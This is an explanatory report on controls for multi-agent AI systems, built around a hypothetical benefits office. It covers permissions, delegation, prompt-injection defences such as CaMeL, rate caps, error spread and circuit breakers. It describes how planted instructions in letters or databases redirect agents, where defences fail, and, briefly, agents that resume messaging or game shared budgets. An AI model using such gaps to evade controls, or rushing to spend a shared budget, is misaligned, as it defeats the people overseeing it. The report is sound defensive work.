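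The same problem arises when the actions belong to different agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may be able to reach it together. Suppose a records agent can only change bank details (D) and a payment agent can only release payments (P). Together, these abilities allow benefits to be sent to an outsider (F), which is forbidden. The rule is written {D, P} → F. Each agent passes a separate check because neither can produce F alone. To test them together, staff pool their abilities, apply every rule whose conditions are met, add the results to the pool and repeat until nothing new appears. In this example, the pool grows from {D, P} to {D, P, F}, which includes the forbidden result.

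A diagram whose arrows each run from one ability to another cannot show that two abilities are needed together. A computer can run the test quickly on a large system because the work grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the rules. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. The test finds only combinations that someone has already written down as rules, so it complements STPA but cannot replace it.

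Combined actions therefore need their own ratings. The severity scale for agents' actions in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reserves its top level for chains of increasingly serious actions, such as copying data out and then deleting it. The benefits office should likewise rate "change the account, then pay it" as one action.

Maps also go out of date. A supplier may update the model or add an agent, and Reid and colleagues warn that some agents can open new channels while they run. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. This comparison would catch an unknown agent but not a new link between approved ones, so staff should also compare the map with logs of what each agent reads and changes. They should redo the affected ratings whenever a model, tool, supplier or shared record changes. A rating can become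 wrong even if the agents stay the same, for instance if somebody stops backing up the claimant files.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

In May 2026 the six agencies recommended that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They reasoned that security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature, so organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly. They put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

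Some evidence supports starting cautiously. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60%. That benchmark tested an earlier generation of models, so it is weak evidence about current ones. A better argument is that an office that starts too cautiously can give its agents more work later, while one that starts too boldly may not be able to recover lost money or repair the harm to claimants.

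The argument against the recommendation is that caution also has drawbacks. Reid and colleagues do not dispute the recommendation, but they report that many agent systems never get past experiments because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Organisations often respond by restricting agents to narrow procedures, which can still bring large gains but rules out more flexible uses. In a benefits office, slow processing also harms people who are waiting for money.

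The word "non-sensitive" makes the recommendation especially strict for public bodies. Benefit claims contain health and income details, so a literal reading would bar even the intake agent.

Some organisations already go beyond the recommendation. The agencies say that agents already at work in critical infrastructure and defence support "mission-critical capabilities". Reid and colleagues mention a trial by Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, in which agents respond to an outage by moving critical network applications to working hardware. The agencies also set out controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone followed their main recommendation. Widespread use shows that organisations accept the risk, but they may be wrong to do so.

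Supporters of the restriction would need to show that serious failures remain too common even with good controls, and that the restriction would prevent more harm than it would cause through slower or poorer service. They would also need a workable definition of "low-risk", since the agencies give no threshold.

Opponents would need to show that agents do better on a sensitive task than both the existing process and ordinary software, after counting errors and the cost of supervision. They would also need enough trials to rule out rare but serious failures. If an office ran 3,000 test payments without an error, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about one in 1,000, but only if the tests resembled real cases and errors were independent, which they are not when twenty payment agents share a model.

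Neither side has this evidence yet, so the recommendation is a sensible starting point for actions that can cause serious or irreversible harm. The benefits office could let agents sort documents and draft summaries, while staff and ordinary software handle bank details and payments. Even this would depart from the agencies' advice because the documents are sensitive, so the office should record its reasons and restrict what the intake agent can read and send.

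## Setting identities, permissions and delegation

To restrict what the intake agent can read and send, the benefits office must be able to tell that agent from every other program, and something outside the agent must refuse the requests it should not make. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that a rule such as "always ask before deleting" is only text in a model's instructions, which the model can ignore and an attacker can override.

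### An identity for every agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. The agent holds a secret key and a certificate, a signed statement linking the matching public key to that agent. It proves this identity by signing a fresh challenge with the secret key, and others can check the signature without seeing that key.

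Each of the 20 payment agents needs its own key, even though they all run the same software. If they shared one, a thief who copied it could pose as any of them. Staff could not shut out one agent without shutting out the other 19, and the log would not show which agent had released a payment.

The office's registry of approved agents should also record their keys and roles. The agencies advise refusing access to any agent or key not in the registry. If an agent creates a helper, a service outside the agent's control has to register the helper before anything will respond to it.

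Before two agents exchange anything, each should check the other's certificate, a process called mutual authentication. The records agent can then confirm that a request came from the intake agent, and the intake agent can confirm that it is sending health details to the real records agent. But a request with a valid signature can still be unjustified. If a forged letter misleads the intake agent, the agent's request will still be validly signed and the log will look normal.

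### Checking permission at every request

Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts and reuse the result. Suppose the records agent starts at 8:00 with permission to change bank details. At 10:00 staff discover forged letters and withdraw the permission. If the claimant database still relies on the 8:00 check, the agent can keep changing bank details until someone restarts it.

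The agencies call this a stale "allow" and give a hypothetical example. A help-desk system grants an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up, and an attacker later takes over the component. Because the system reuses its old access decisions, the attacker can reach account functions, and from there the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The remedy is a central service that checks each request against the current rules. It should consider the facts of the case as well as the agent's role. A payment agent might confirm that an account is verified when a claim joins the queue, then release the money six hours later. If the account on the claim changes in between, the money could go to an unverified account, so the service should check the account at the moment of release.

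The agencies also recommend giving an agent credentials for one privileged action only and having them expire when the job is done. An attacker who breaks into an idle payment agent would then find no working credentials for the payment system.

Checking every request need not add much delay. In Muruaga's test system, 99% of checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, though the test used an idle computer and excluded network delays. A bigger concern is that the office then depends on one service. If it fails, staff must either stop work or let requests through unchecked. Stopping is safer for payments, because the office can usually make them a few hours late but often cannot recover them once made.

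### Limiting what an agent can pass on

Delegation needs its own rule, because an agent could otherwise create a helper with more access than it has itself. A child agent's permissions must lie within the overlap of its parent's permissions and the needs of its task:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ N(task)

Suppose the intake agent may read claims, read documents and write summaries. It creates a helper to transcribe a handwritten letter, and the helper requests permission to read documents and send email. The helper may only read documents, because that is the only permission on both lists. It cannot send email because the intake agent cannot, and it cannot read claims because the job does not require it.

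Muruaga applies a similar rule to four things: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). When one agent delegates to another, the two sets of rules combine as follows:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When an agent delegates to another, the child agent cannot receive permissions its parent lacks, and it inherits all of its parent's prohibitions, to which more can be added. Whatever the parent has already used of its allowance also counts against the child's, so an agent cannot reset a limit by creating helpers. Muruaga proves that under these rules the resources an agent can affect never grow with each delegation. The proof assumes that software outside the agents calculates the overlap in permissions.

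The agencies add that every delegation should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The record for the helper might show that a named caseworker authorised the intake agent, which authorised helper 7 to read one letter until 10:15. If the caseworker's authorisation was a mistake, staff can trace everything that came from it.

OAuth, which many websites use to give one service limited access to another, already has an extension that can record who is acting for whom. Muruaga notes, however, that recording the chain does not narrow the permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect with credentials for agents, so that a service could verify both the agent and the person who delegated to it. It also proposes turning permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that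 people can audit. Verifying the chain shows who is responsible, but the permissions can still be too broad.

### Confused deputies

The delegation rule limits the authority an agent can pass to its helpers, but it does not restrict requests to agents that have their own authority. For example, the intake agent and its helpers cannot change bank details, but the intake agent can ask the records agent, which has that permission, to change them.

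An agent is a confused deputy when it uses its high access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The agencies describe an update agent with permission to write anywhere on a company's computers. Someone outside the privileged IT group tells it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks.

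One defence is for an agent to do only what both it and the person behind the request are permitted to do. Anyone can post a letter, so a letter should carry only the right to submit documents, and the records agent refuses if one asks for a change of bank details. A claimant who has signed in may change their own account, so the agent accepts the same request from them for that account only. For this to work, the request must identify the person who started it, not just the intake agent that passed it on.

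This defence would block every payment, because claimants have no right to release money themselves. The office should instead limit what others can request from the payment agents. A payment agent could accept only a claim number, look up the amount and account itself, and pay only if a caseworker's approval is on file.

Separation of duties, an old rule from accounting, prevents one person from completing a sensitive process alone. The agencies recommend it for agents too, with separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. In the benefits office, no agent may both change bank details and release money. The rule protects less here than among clerks, because the records and payment agents may share a model and accept the same forgery, whereas a second clerk may notice something odd and refuse.

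### What each agent can reach through others

The office follows this rule because the records agent changes bank details and the payment agents release money. Suppose the office later adds a link that lets the intake agent ask a payment agent to send an approved benefit early when a claimant faces eviction. The intake agent can now ask the records agent to change the claimant's bank details and a payment agent to pay into the new account, although it isn't permitted to do either itself.

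Staff can find such cases by calculating each agent's reach:

1. List the sensitive actions the agent can take itself.
2. Add those that other agents will take at its request.
3. Do the same for every agent that those agents can ask, until the list stops growing.
4. Compare the list with the forbidden combinations.

| Agent | Sensitive action of its own | Sensitive actions it can request | Forbidden combination? |
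|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | None | Change bank details; release money | Yes |
| Eligibility | None | Release money, if a caseworker approves | No |
| Records | Change bank details | None | No |
| Payment | Release money | None | No |

Removing the new link would resolve the problem shown in the table, but a forged letter could still change the claimant's file and so redirect the next scheduled payment. Staff should therefore repeat the calculation with links through shared data included, which would show that the records agent can redirect money on its own.

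The office can cut the link that lets intake request changes to bank details. Both of intake's harmful routes use that link, and the office can manage without it if claimants sign in to change their accounts or staff phone them to confirm. Intake could still ask for a misspelt street name to be fixed, but it should not be able to request a new phone number, because a forger could then arrange to answer the confirmation call. The office has to keep the link from records to payment, because the payment agents need an account number. The records agent could still change an account by mistake, so the office also needs the block on payments to unverified accounts.

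### Blocking combinations as agents work

Besides using reach, which shows what agents could do together, Muruaga's system keeps a history of the types of action in each session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. It can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a confidential file, copying it into a shared document and sending the document on.

Muruaga tested the system by assuming that an attacker had taken full control of the model. After the agent's first legitimate action, the test software inserted the attacker's action directly, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, messaging and travel software. Attempts to send data or money to an attacker succeeded 75–100% of the time without the system, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with it. The system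 reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to delete things and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to alter them.

The protection reduced agents' completion of their proper tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving the most sensitive actions. In the banking tests, which most resemble the benefits office, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with those approvals.

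Results also depend heavily on the list of forbidden pairs. On another benchmark, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair let 39.9% through. Each test setting had a short list of three to nine pairs.

The benefits office could not use the system unchanged, because the system loses its history of actions when a session ends. One agent could change an account on Monday and another could pay into it on Friday, and the system would not detect the forbidden pair. Within one long session, a change to one claimant's account could block payments to everybody else. The office should instead keep a separate history in each claimant's file. It must also run the 20 payment agents' checks one at a time for each file, or two actions could both pass before the history includes either of them.

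### Separating data from commands

The forged letter works because the agent takes instructions from text that it should treat only as information. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Training can make a model more likely to ignore planted instructions, but it cannot guarantee that the model will.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

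1. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, such as an address. It has no tools, so it cannot act.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against the organisation's rules. One rule might prevent an account number from a letter from entering a claimant's file.

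An order hidden in a letter then has no effect on the plan. But the letter can still contain a false address, and CaMeL protects much less against false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced the success rate of such attacks only from 49.1% to 23.1%.

False data can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner has to prepare for screens it cannot see, so the average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. A fake cookie notice could make the agent run a branch that the planner had written for real ones. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

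#### Several agents that each use CaMeL

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection can fail when one agent passes a request to another. They applied CaMeL to each of three agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction, which had no effect on the first two agents. But the coordinator included the summary, with the instruction still in it, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the entire request as a trusted command, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

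Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that an agent can use one tool's result in a request to another, which most useful systems allow.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner gets only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that contains tool output. For example, the intake agent could tell the records agent to "compare this address with the file" and send the address separately as data.

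On an adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% represents about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all of which crossed between agents as described above. The measured gain over ordinary CaMeL is tiny, so the best reason to use multi-CaMeL is the proof. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even when unprotected, but the attacks did not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite larger tests in which every leading model sometimes failed.

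#### Checking the whole plan in advance

CaMeL checks rules as each action comes up, so an agent may finish part of a task before a rule stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and tests the rules against all of them. The benefits office could require AG(release ⇒ verified), which means that an agent may release money only if the account is verified, at every step of every path. If a path breaks the rule, the software shows the planning model where, so the model can try again.

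In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had made unsafe, such as one that disconnected a computer without approval. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the test shows what advance checking adds but is not a fair comparison of the two systems. Some rules can only be checked while the plan runs, because they depend on facts such as who can read a file at that moment. Of CaMeL's 28 rules on actions, CaMeLoT could fully check 22 in advance.

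#### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that agents perform tasks about as well with CaMeL as without it. Later tests are less favourable. The table gives results for ordinary tasks with no attack present.

| Design | Test | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | Peters-Gill and colleagues, industrial maintenance tasks | 21.6 points fewer on average; 13.4 fewer with the two strongest models |
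| Multi-CaMeL | The same | 24.8 points fewer on average; about 14 fewer with the two strongest models |
| CaMeL on one agent | Nikolaou and colleagues, AgentDojo | 49 of 97 completed |
| CaMeLoT on one agent | The same | 51 of 97 completed |

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in one run but completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent look at each result before choosing its next step, completed 59. Nikolaou and colleagues' figure of 49 came from a different set-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so stronger planners would probably do better.

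However, these systems may block harmless tasks even with stronger models. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 harmless tasks because the plans broke a security rule. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched such rules off, so their figures probably understate what an office with strict rules would lose.

CaMeL is also hard to use for intake, because its planner has to write the steps before the documents are read. The office could use CaMeL for predictable parts of the work, such as copying an address into a field, and send unusual letters to staff.

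### NIST's work on agent identity

Offices that want to buy these controls will find that the standards are unfinished. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) set out a plan for NIST to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. They intend to build examples from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

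The candidates include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM can create and withdraw accounts across several systems. The plan also covers linking agents to the people they act for, logging their actions and tracking where their data came from.

In their paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on NIST's next steps in November.

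In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a NIST series on why agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with principles for the systems that manage those identities. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that a service accepts as proof of permission. These guidelines are not specific to agents, but a stolen token would let an attacker act as an agent without manipulating its model.

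### Outside agents, slow revocation and permitted harm

A registry works well when one organisation runs it. A bank's agent will not be on the benefits office's list, so the two organisations must agree on who issues identities and what each role permits. This is difficult even within one government. Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on identity systems, told NIST in March that this infrastructure was still maturing and did not yet meet expectations for agents.

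NIST's first project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a claimant's AI assistant. If the assistant uses the claimant's password, the office may not know it is dealing with an agent. Until there is a standard, the office should give an assistant no more authority than the signed-in claimant has, and ask the claimant to confirm any change of bank details through a separate channel.

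Withdrawing permission can also take too long. Suppose the payment system accepts a token for ten minutes without checking whether it is still valid, and each of the 20 payment agents releases one payment a second. After staff revoke the tokens, the agents could still release up to 12,000 payments. Checking every request would prevent most of these, but it cannot recall payments that have already reached the bank. Staff must also revoke the permissions of any helpers and tell partner organisations about the change. None of the tests above measured how long withdrawing permission takes for a large group of agents.

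Harmful actions that an agent has permission to take are the hardest to prevent. Muruaga's system blocked every attempt to steal data on the benchmark, but 60.4% of attacks meant to do harm directly succeeded because each needed only one permitted action. OpenAI's agents likewise needed only ordinary access to resume exchanging messages in July.

An eligibility agent in the benefits office could misread one employer's payslips and, without exceeding its permissions, propose refusing every claimant who works there. If a fault marked the same claims as unpaid every hour, the 20 payment agents could pay them again every hour all night. Their permissions would allow this because each payment would go to an approved claimant's verified account, and no permission limits the total number of payments.

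## Limiting the speed, volume and spread of actions

Limits on how much agents can do restrict the damage they can cause within their permissions, even when nobody foresaw the fault. To set these limits, the office has to decide how much damage it could bear.

### How much can go wrong before a stop

A simple product gives the most that a group of agents can lose before somebody stops it:

loss ≤ actions per minute × minutes until the agents stop × loss per action

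Suppose each of the benefits office's 20 payment agents can make 6 payments a minute, and staff need 30 minutes to notice a fault and stop them. In that time, the agents could make 20 × 6 × 30 = 3,600 payments of $400 each, or $1.44 million in total. If all 20 agents shared a cap of 10 payments a minute, they could make at most 300 payments, worth $120,000.

The office can base the cap on the largest loss it can tolerate. If it can absorb a loss of $60,000, takes 30 minutes to stop the agents and sends $400 per payment, the cap is 5 payments a minute, or 2,400 in an eight-hour day. An office with 4,000 payments to make a day would have to run the agents for longer, accept a larger possible loss or stop them sooner. Halving the time it takes to stop them would double the cap without increasing the possible loss.

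This estimate uses an average payment of $400, but a forger would aim for the largest payments. If the largest is $5,000, 300 payments could cost $1.5 million. The office should therefore cap the total dollar amount paid each minute as well as the number of payments. A cap of $4,000 a minute would limit the half-hour loss to $120,000 whatever the size of each payment, although staff would have to make any $5,000 payment themselves.

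A fault could also last longer than 30 minutes. If it starts in the evening and nobody notices for 12 hours, agents that keep to 10 payments a minute will still release 7,200 payments, or $2.88 million. A daily budget would limit the loss, and the office can set it at the total that caseworkers have approved. If they approved 900 claims worth $360,000, the payment system should release no more than that. It should also refuse a second payment on the same approval, or duplicates could use up the budget before genuine claimants are paid.

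### Why the cap has to cover the whole group

A cap on each agent does not limit total payments if the number of agents can grow. Suppose a program responds to a backlog by starting 40 more payment agents, for a total of 60. At 6 payments a minute each, they could release $4.32 million in half an hour without any agent exceeding its own limit. The shared cap would still allow only 10 payments a minute across all of them.

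Delegation can multiply agents even faster. If every agent may create three helpers, four levels of delegation produce 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents, including the first, while two levels produce 13. Errors also spread further in longer chains. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a measure of how far an error spread rose from 0.9 in three-stage pipelines to 4.6 in seven-stage ones. It stayed below 1 when a model directing the work could compare each result with a trusted earlier value, so reliable checks along the way make a long chain less dangerous.

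Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms that run agents should cap the number of helpers, their rate of requests and their use of computing resources.

#### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, is an expensive example from finance of limits that did not cover the whole group. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones. On August 1, that server ran old code that could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

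The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but exceeding it did not block any orders, and no firm-wide limit blocked them either. Staff monitored the positions on a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, it said that 97 automated emails had referred to the error before the market opened and that nobody had acted on them.

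The penalty was the first under the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Those limits must apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself, which makes them shared caps. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. These requirements were already law when Knight failed, so an auditor should ask for a demonstration that a cap blocks actions that would exceed it.

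The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The benefits office can likewise compare payments released with claims approved. This check can detect a fault without identifying its cause, and it would reveal a mismatch like Knight's within seconds.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

The program that counts payments must sit between the agents and the payment system, and only that program should hold the credentials to pay. One common design is a token bucket, which holds up to, say, 20 tokens and gains 10 a minute. Each payment uses one token, and agents must wait when the bucket is empty. This allows short bursts, so the half-hour maximum becomes 20 + 10 × 30 = 320 payments. All the agents must draw on the same bucket. If the office ran a separate one on each of four servers, its cap of 10 a minute would in practice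 be 40.

Developers often leave such limits out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for AI agents that trade shares. Seven had published code, and none of the seven had a limit on losses or holdings that was enforced outside the model. The paper for one design described a risk-control agent and an automatic loss limit that were missing from its code. An office buying a package of agents should test each limit by trying to exceed it before relying on that limit.

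| Limit | How the office could choose it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per minute | Tolerable loss ÷ (minutes to stop × loss per payment) | One counter in front of the payment system |
| Money per day | The total that caseworkers approved | The payment system's ledger |
| Number of agents | The number needed on the busiest normal day | The service that issues identities |
| Delegation depth | The longest chain that real tasks have needed | The service that registers helpers |
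| Readers per message | Few enough for errors to die out | The message service and file permissions |
| Size of a compartment | The number of cases staff could correct by hand | Separate queues, databases and credentials |

### The spread number

A rate cap does little against a wrong entry that agents copy from one another slowly. For that, the office needs to know how many further errors each error causes. This is the spread number, R:

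R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that each output reaches, and p is the chance that each one accepts an error and passes it on. If six agents read each case summary and p is 0.25, then R = 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. One error leads to an average of 1.5 more, then 2.25, then about 3.4. If only three agents read each summary, R falls to 0.75 and the errors die out. The expected number of affected agents, including the first, is then 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4.

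An error can die out by chance even when R is above 1. Wang and Saxena, who use the same formula for malicious instructions, calculate the chance q that an outbreak dies out as the smallest solution of q = (1 − p + pq)ᵏ. With six readers (k = 6) and p = 0.25, q is about 0.34. An office could therefore plant one error as a test, see it disappear and wrongly conclude that its agents reliably stop errors from spreading.

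A model that resists planted instructions does not make a widely read channel safe either. The most resistant model in one set of published tests followed them 10.7% of the time. With ten readers, R (the average number of agents that each compromised agent compromises) would be 1.07 if every agent that followed the instructions also passed them on. That assumption is pessimistic, but doubling the number of readers cancels the benefit of a model that is twice as resistant.

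#### Testing the formula on agents

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested the effect of k with six copies of the model grok-4.3. Over 36 tasks, they planted a false claim in one copy and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that accepted the claim, on average | Share of neighbours that accepted it |
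|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | One third |
| 4 | 1.333 | One third |
| 5 | 1.667 | One third |

The result matches the formula closely, but the researchers had told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and the agents followed the more reliable one every time. The experiment confirms that more links spread a claim further when p stays fixed, but it does not estimate p for ordinary work. In the 12 tasks run to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had either four or five. The experiment used six agents, which is too few for a claim to keep spreading for long.

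Cutting links can also reduce accuracy, because agents that compare independent answers can correct one another. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65% of the time, it must hear from 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If each existing error produces an average of 0.04 new errors per link, errors die out with up to 24 links per agent, so the office can reach 90% accuracy and still contain errors. At 0.08 new errors per link, the maximum is 12 links, which is too few for 90% accuracy. The calculation assumes independent mistakes, so it overstates the accuracy of any group of agents that share a model.

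Limiting the number of messages each agent sends can replace a limit on how many readers it has. If an agent must divide a fixed number of messages among its readers, adding readers does not raise R, because each reader receives fewer messages.

#### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that every agent has the same k and p, that readers decide independently, that no reader has seen the error before and that k stays the same at every step. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists factors that shift the threshold in practice, including repeated contact, shared causes of failure and limited capacity. The office therefore has to estimate R in its own system, for example by planting harmless errors and counting the copies.

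Averages can also hide one very influential agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measured an attack spreading between agents, found that each agent affected early on affected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but in one case a single agent affected 19. These figures come from only three runs per model, but they give the office a reason to put the strictest limit on the agent with the most readers, which here is probably intake.

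R also says nothing about correlated failure. No error passes between the agents, so R would be zero and limiting messages would not help.

### Separating agents into compartments

Separating agents into compartments limits the damage even when the estimate of R is wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend segmenting agents to contain failures and putting high-risk agents in separate domains. The benefits office could divide its 20 payment agents into four groups of five, each serving a quarter of claimants with its own queue, database and credentials. A corrupted record or stolen credential in one group could then affect only that group's claimants.

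The separation has to cover every channel through which agents could affect each other. In the benefits office, a shared notes file would undo it, as the shared service did at OpenAI.

Four groups that run the same model still share its blind spots. The office can reduce this risk by giving one group a new model version a week before the others. Compartments also waste some capacity, since one group may have a backlog while another is idle. A program that automatically moves the backlog to the idle group may spread the fault as well.

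### Circuit breakers and their record in markets

A cap keeps agents below a set speed, while a circuit breaker halts them when some measurement looks wrong. *HiveMind* (2026), a system that schedules requests from many agents, uses a simple circuit breaker. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, it rejects all new requests for 10 seconds. It then lets one request through and resumes normal service only if that request succeeds.

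*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers for large groups of agents that trade with one another. The breakers would respond to a small anomaly, such as a sudden rise in transactions, by slowing particular agents. They would respond to a severe one by pausing all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

#### The flash crash of 2010

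Stock markets have used circuit breakers for decades, with mixed results. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell about 9%, losing nearly $1 trillion in value, and recovered within the hour. A program selling a large block of stock-index futures contributed to the fall. It limited its sales to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. As fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. A limit that rises with activity loosens when the office most needs it, so a cap on payments should be a fixed number.

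An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange helped end the fall. The market-wide circuit breakers in place at the time did not trigger because their lowest threshold was a 10% drop. US exchanges now halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day.

#### China's breakers in 2016

China's experience is the main argument against circuit breakers. On January 4, 2016, the first trading day under new rules, a leading share index fell 5%, which halted trading for 15 minutes. Soon after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%, which closed the market for the day. The same thing happened on January 7, within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the circuit breakers that evening.

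Critics argue that a threshold for halting trading hastens the selling it is meant to prevent, a problem economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to halt once the market has fallen 7% has good reason to sell at 6%, and when many investors do this, they push the fall to 7%.

Defenders of circuit breakers reply that China's design was unusually bad. Only two percentage points separated the pause from the full-day closure, so investors returned from the pause knowing they might have only minutes left to sell. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and might have sold anyway. In March 2020, US markets hit the 7% threshold on four days, but reopened each time and never reached 13%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without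 breakers, but it does support leaving a wide gap between a short pause and a full stop.

The magnet effect occurs only when participants can foresee the threshold and gain by acting before it is reached. A payment agent gains nothing by paying early, but agents that share a daily allowance can gain by spending it before others do. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent spends freely on its own task until the pool is empty and all the work stalls. An agent that could see the pool running low might spend even faster. The institute advises hiding trigger conditions from participants so that agents cannot game them. Giving each agent a reserved share would also remove the reason to hurry.

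### Tests of limits on AI trading agents

Wang and Saxena tested such limits on AI agents most directly. They asked three current models how they would trade a holding of 300 shares in various situations, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made those decisions. When 400 agents received a false report that regulators were investigating the company, they all tried to sell within a few minutes. The price fell by almost 10% on average, compared with 0.1% in a market without agents.

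| Control on the 400 agents | Average deepest fall after the false report |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5–9.6% |
| Stop any agent that has lost 3%, and cap each holding at 300 shares | 3.6% |
| Freeze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within one minute | 1.1% |
| Require a second source before acting on news | 0.1% |

The freeze worked because a simple rule applied it without waiting for a model to respond. Many agents sold before losing anything, so their individual loss limits came too late. Requiring a second source removed the agents' effect after false news but did not help when they reacted to a falling price.

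US exchanges pause trading in an individual large stock when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. A simulated version of this pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the false report. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the gap never grew large enough. The benefits office's breaker would have the same problem if it compared this hour's payments with the last hour's, because a fault that grew gradually would also shift the baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the same weekday last month, avoids this.

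What agents do on reaching a limit matters as much as where the limit is set. Replacing the 3% loss limit with an order to sell at the same loss caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. A limit on a group of agents should halt activity and leave any corrective action for later.

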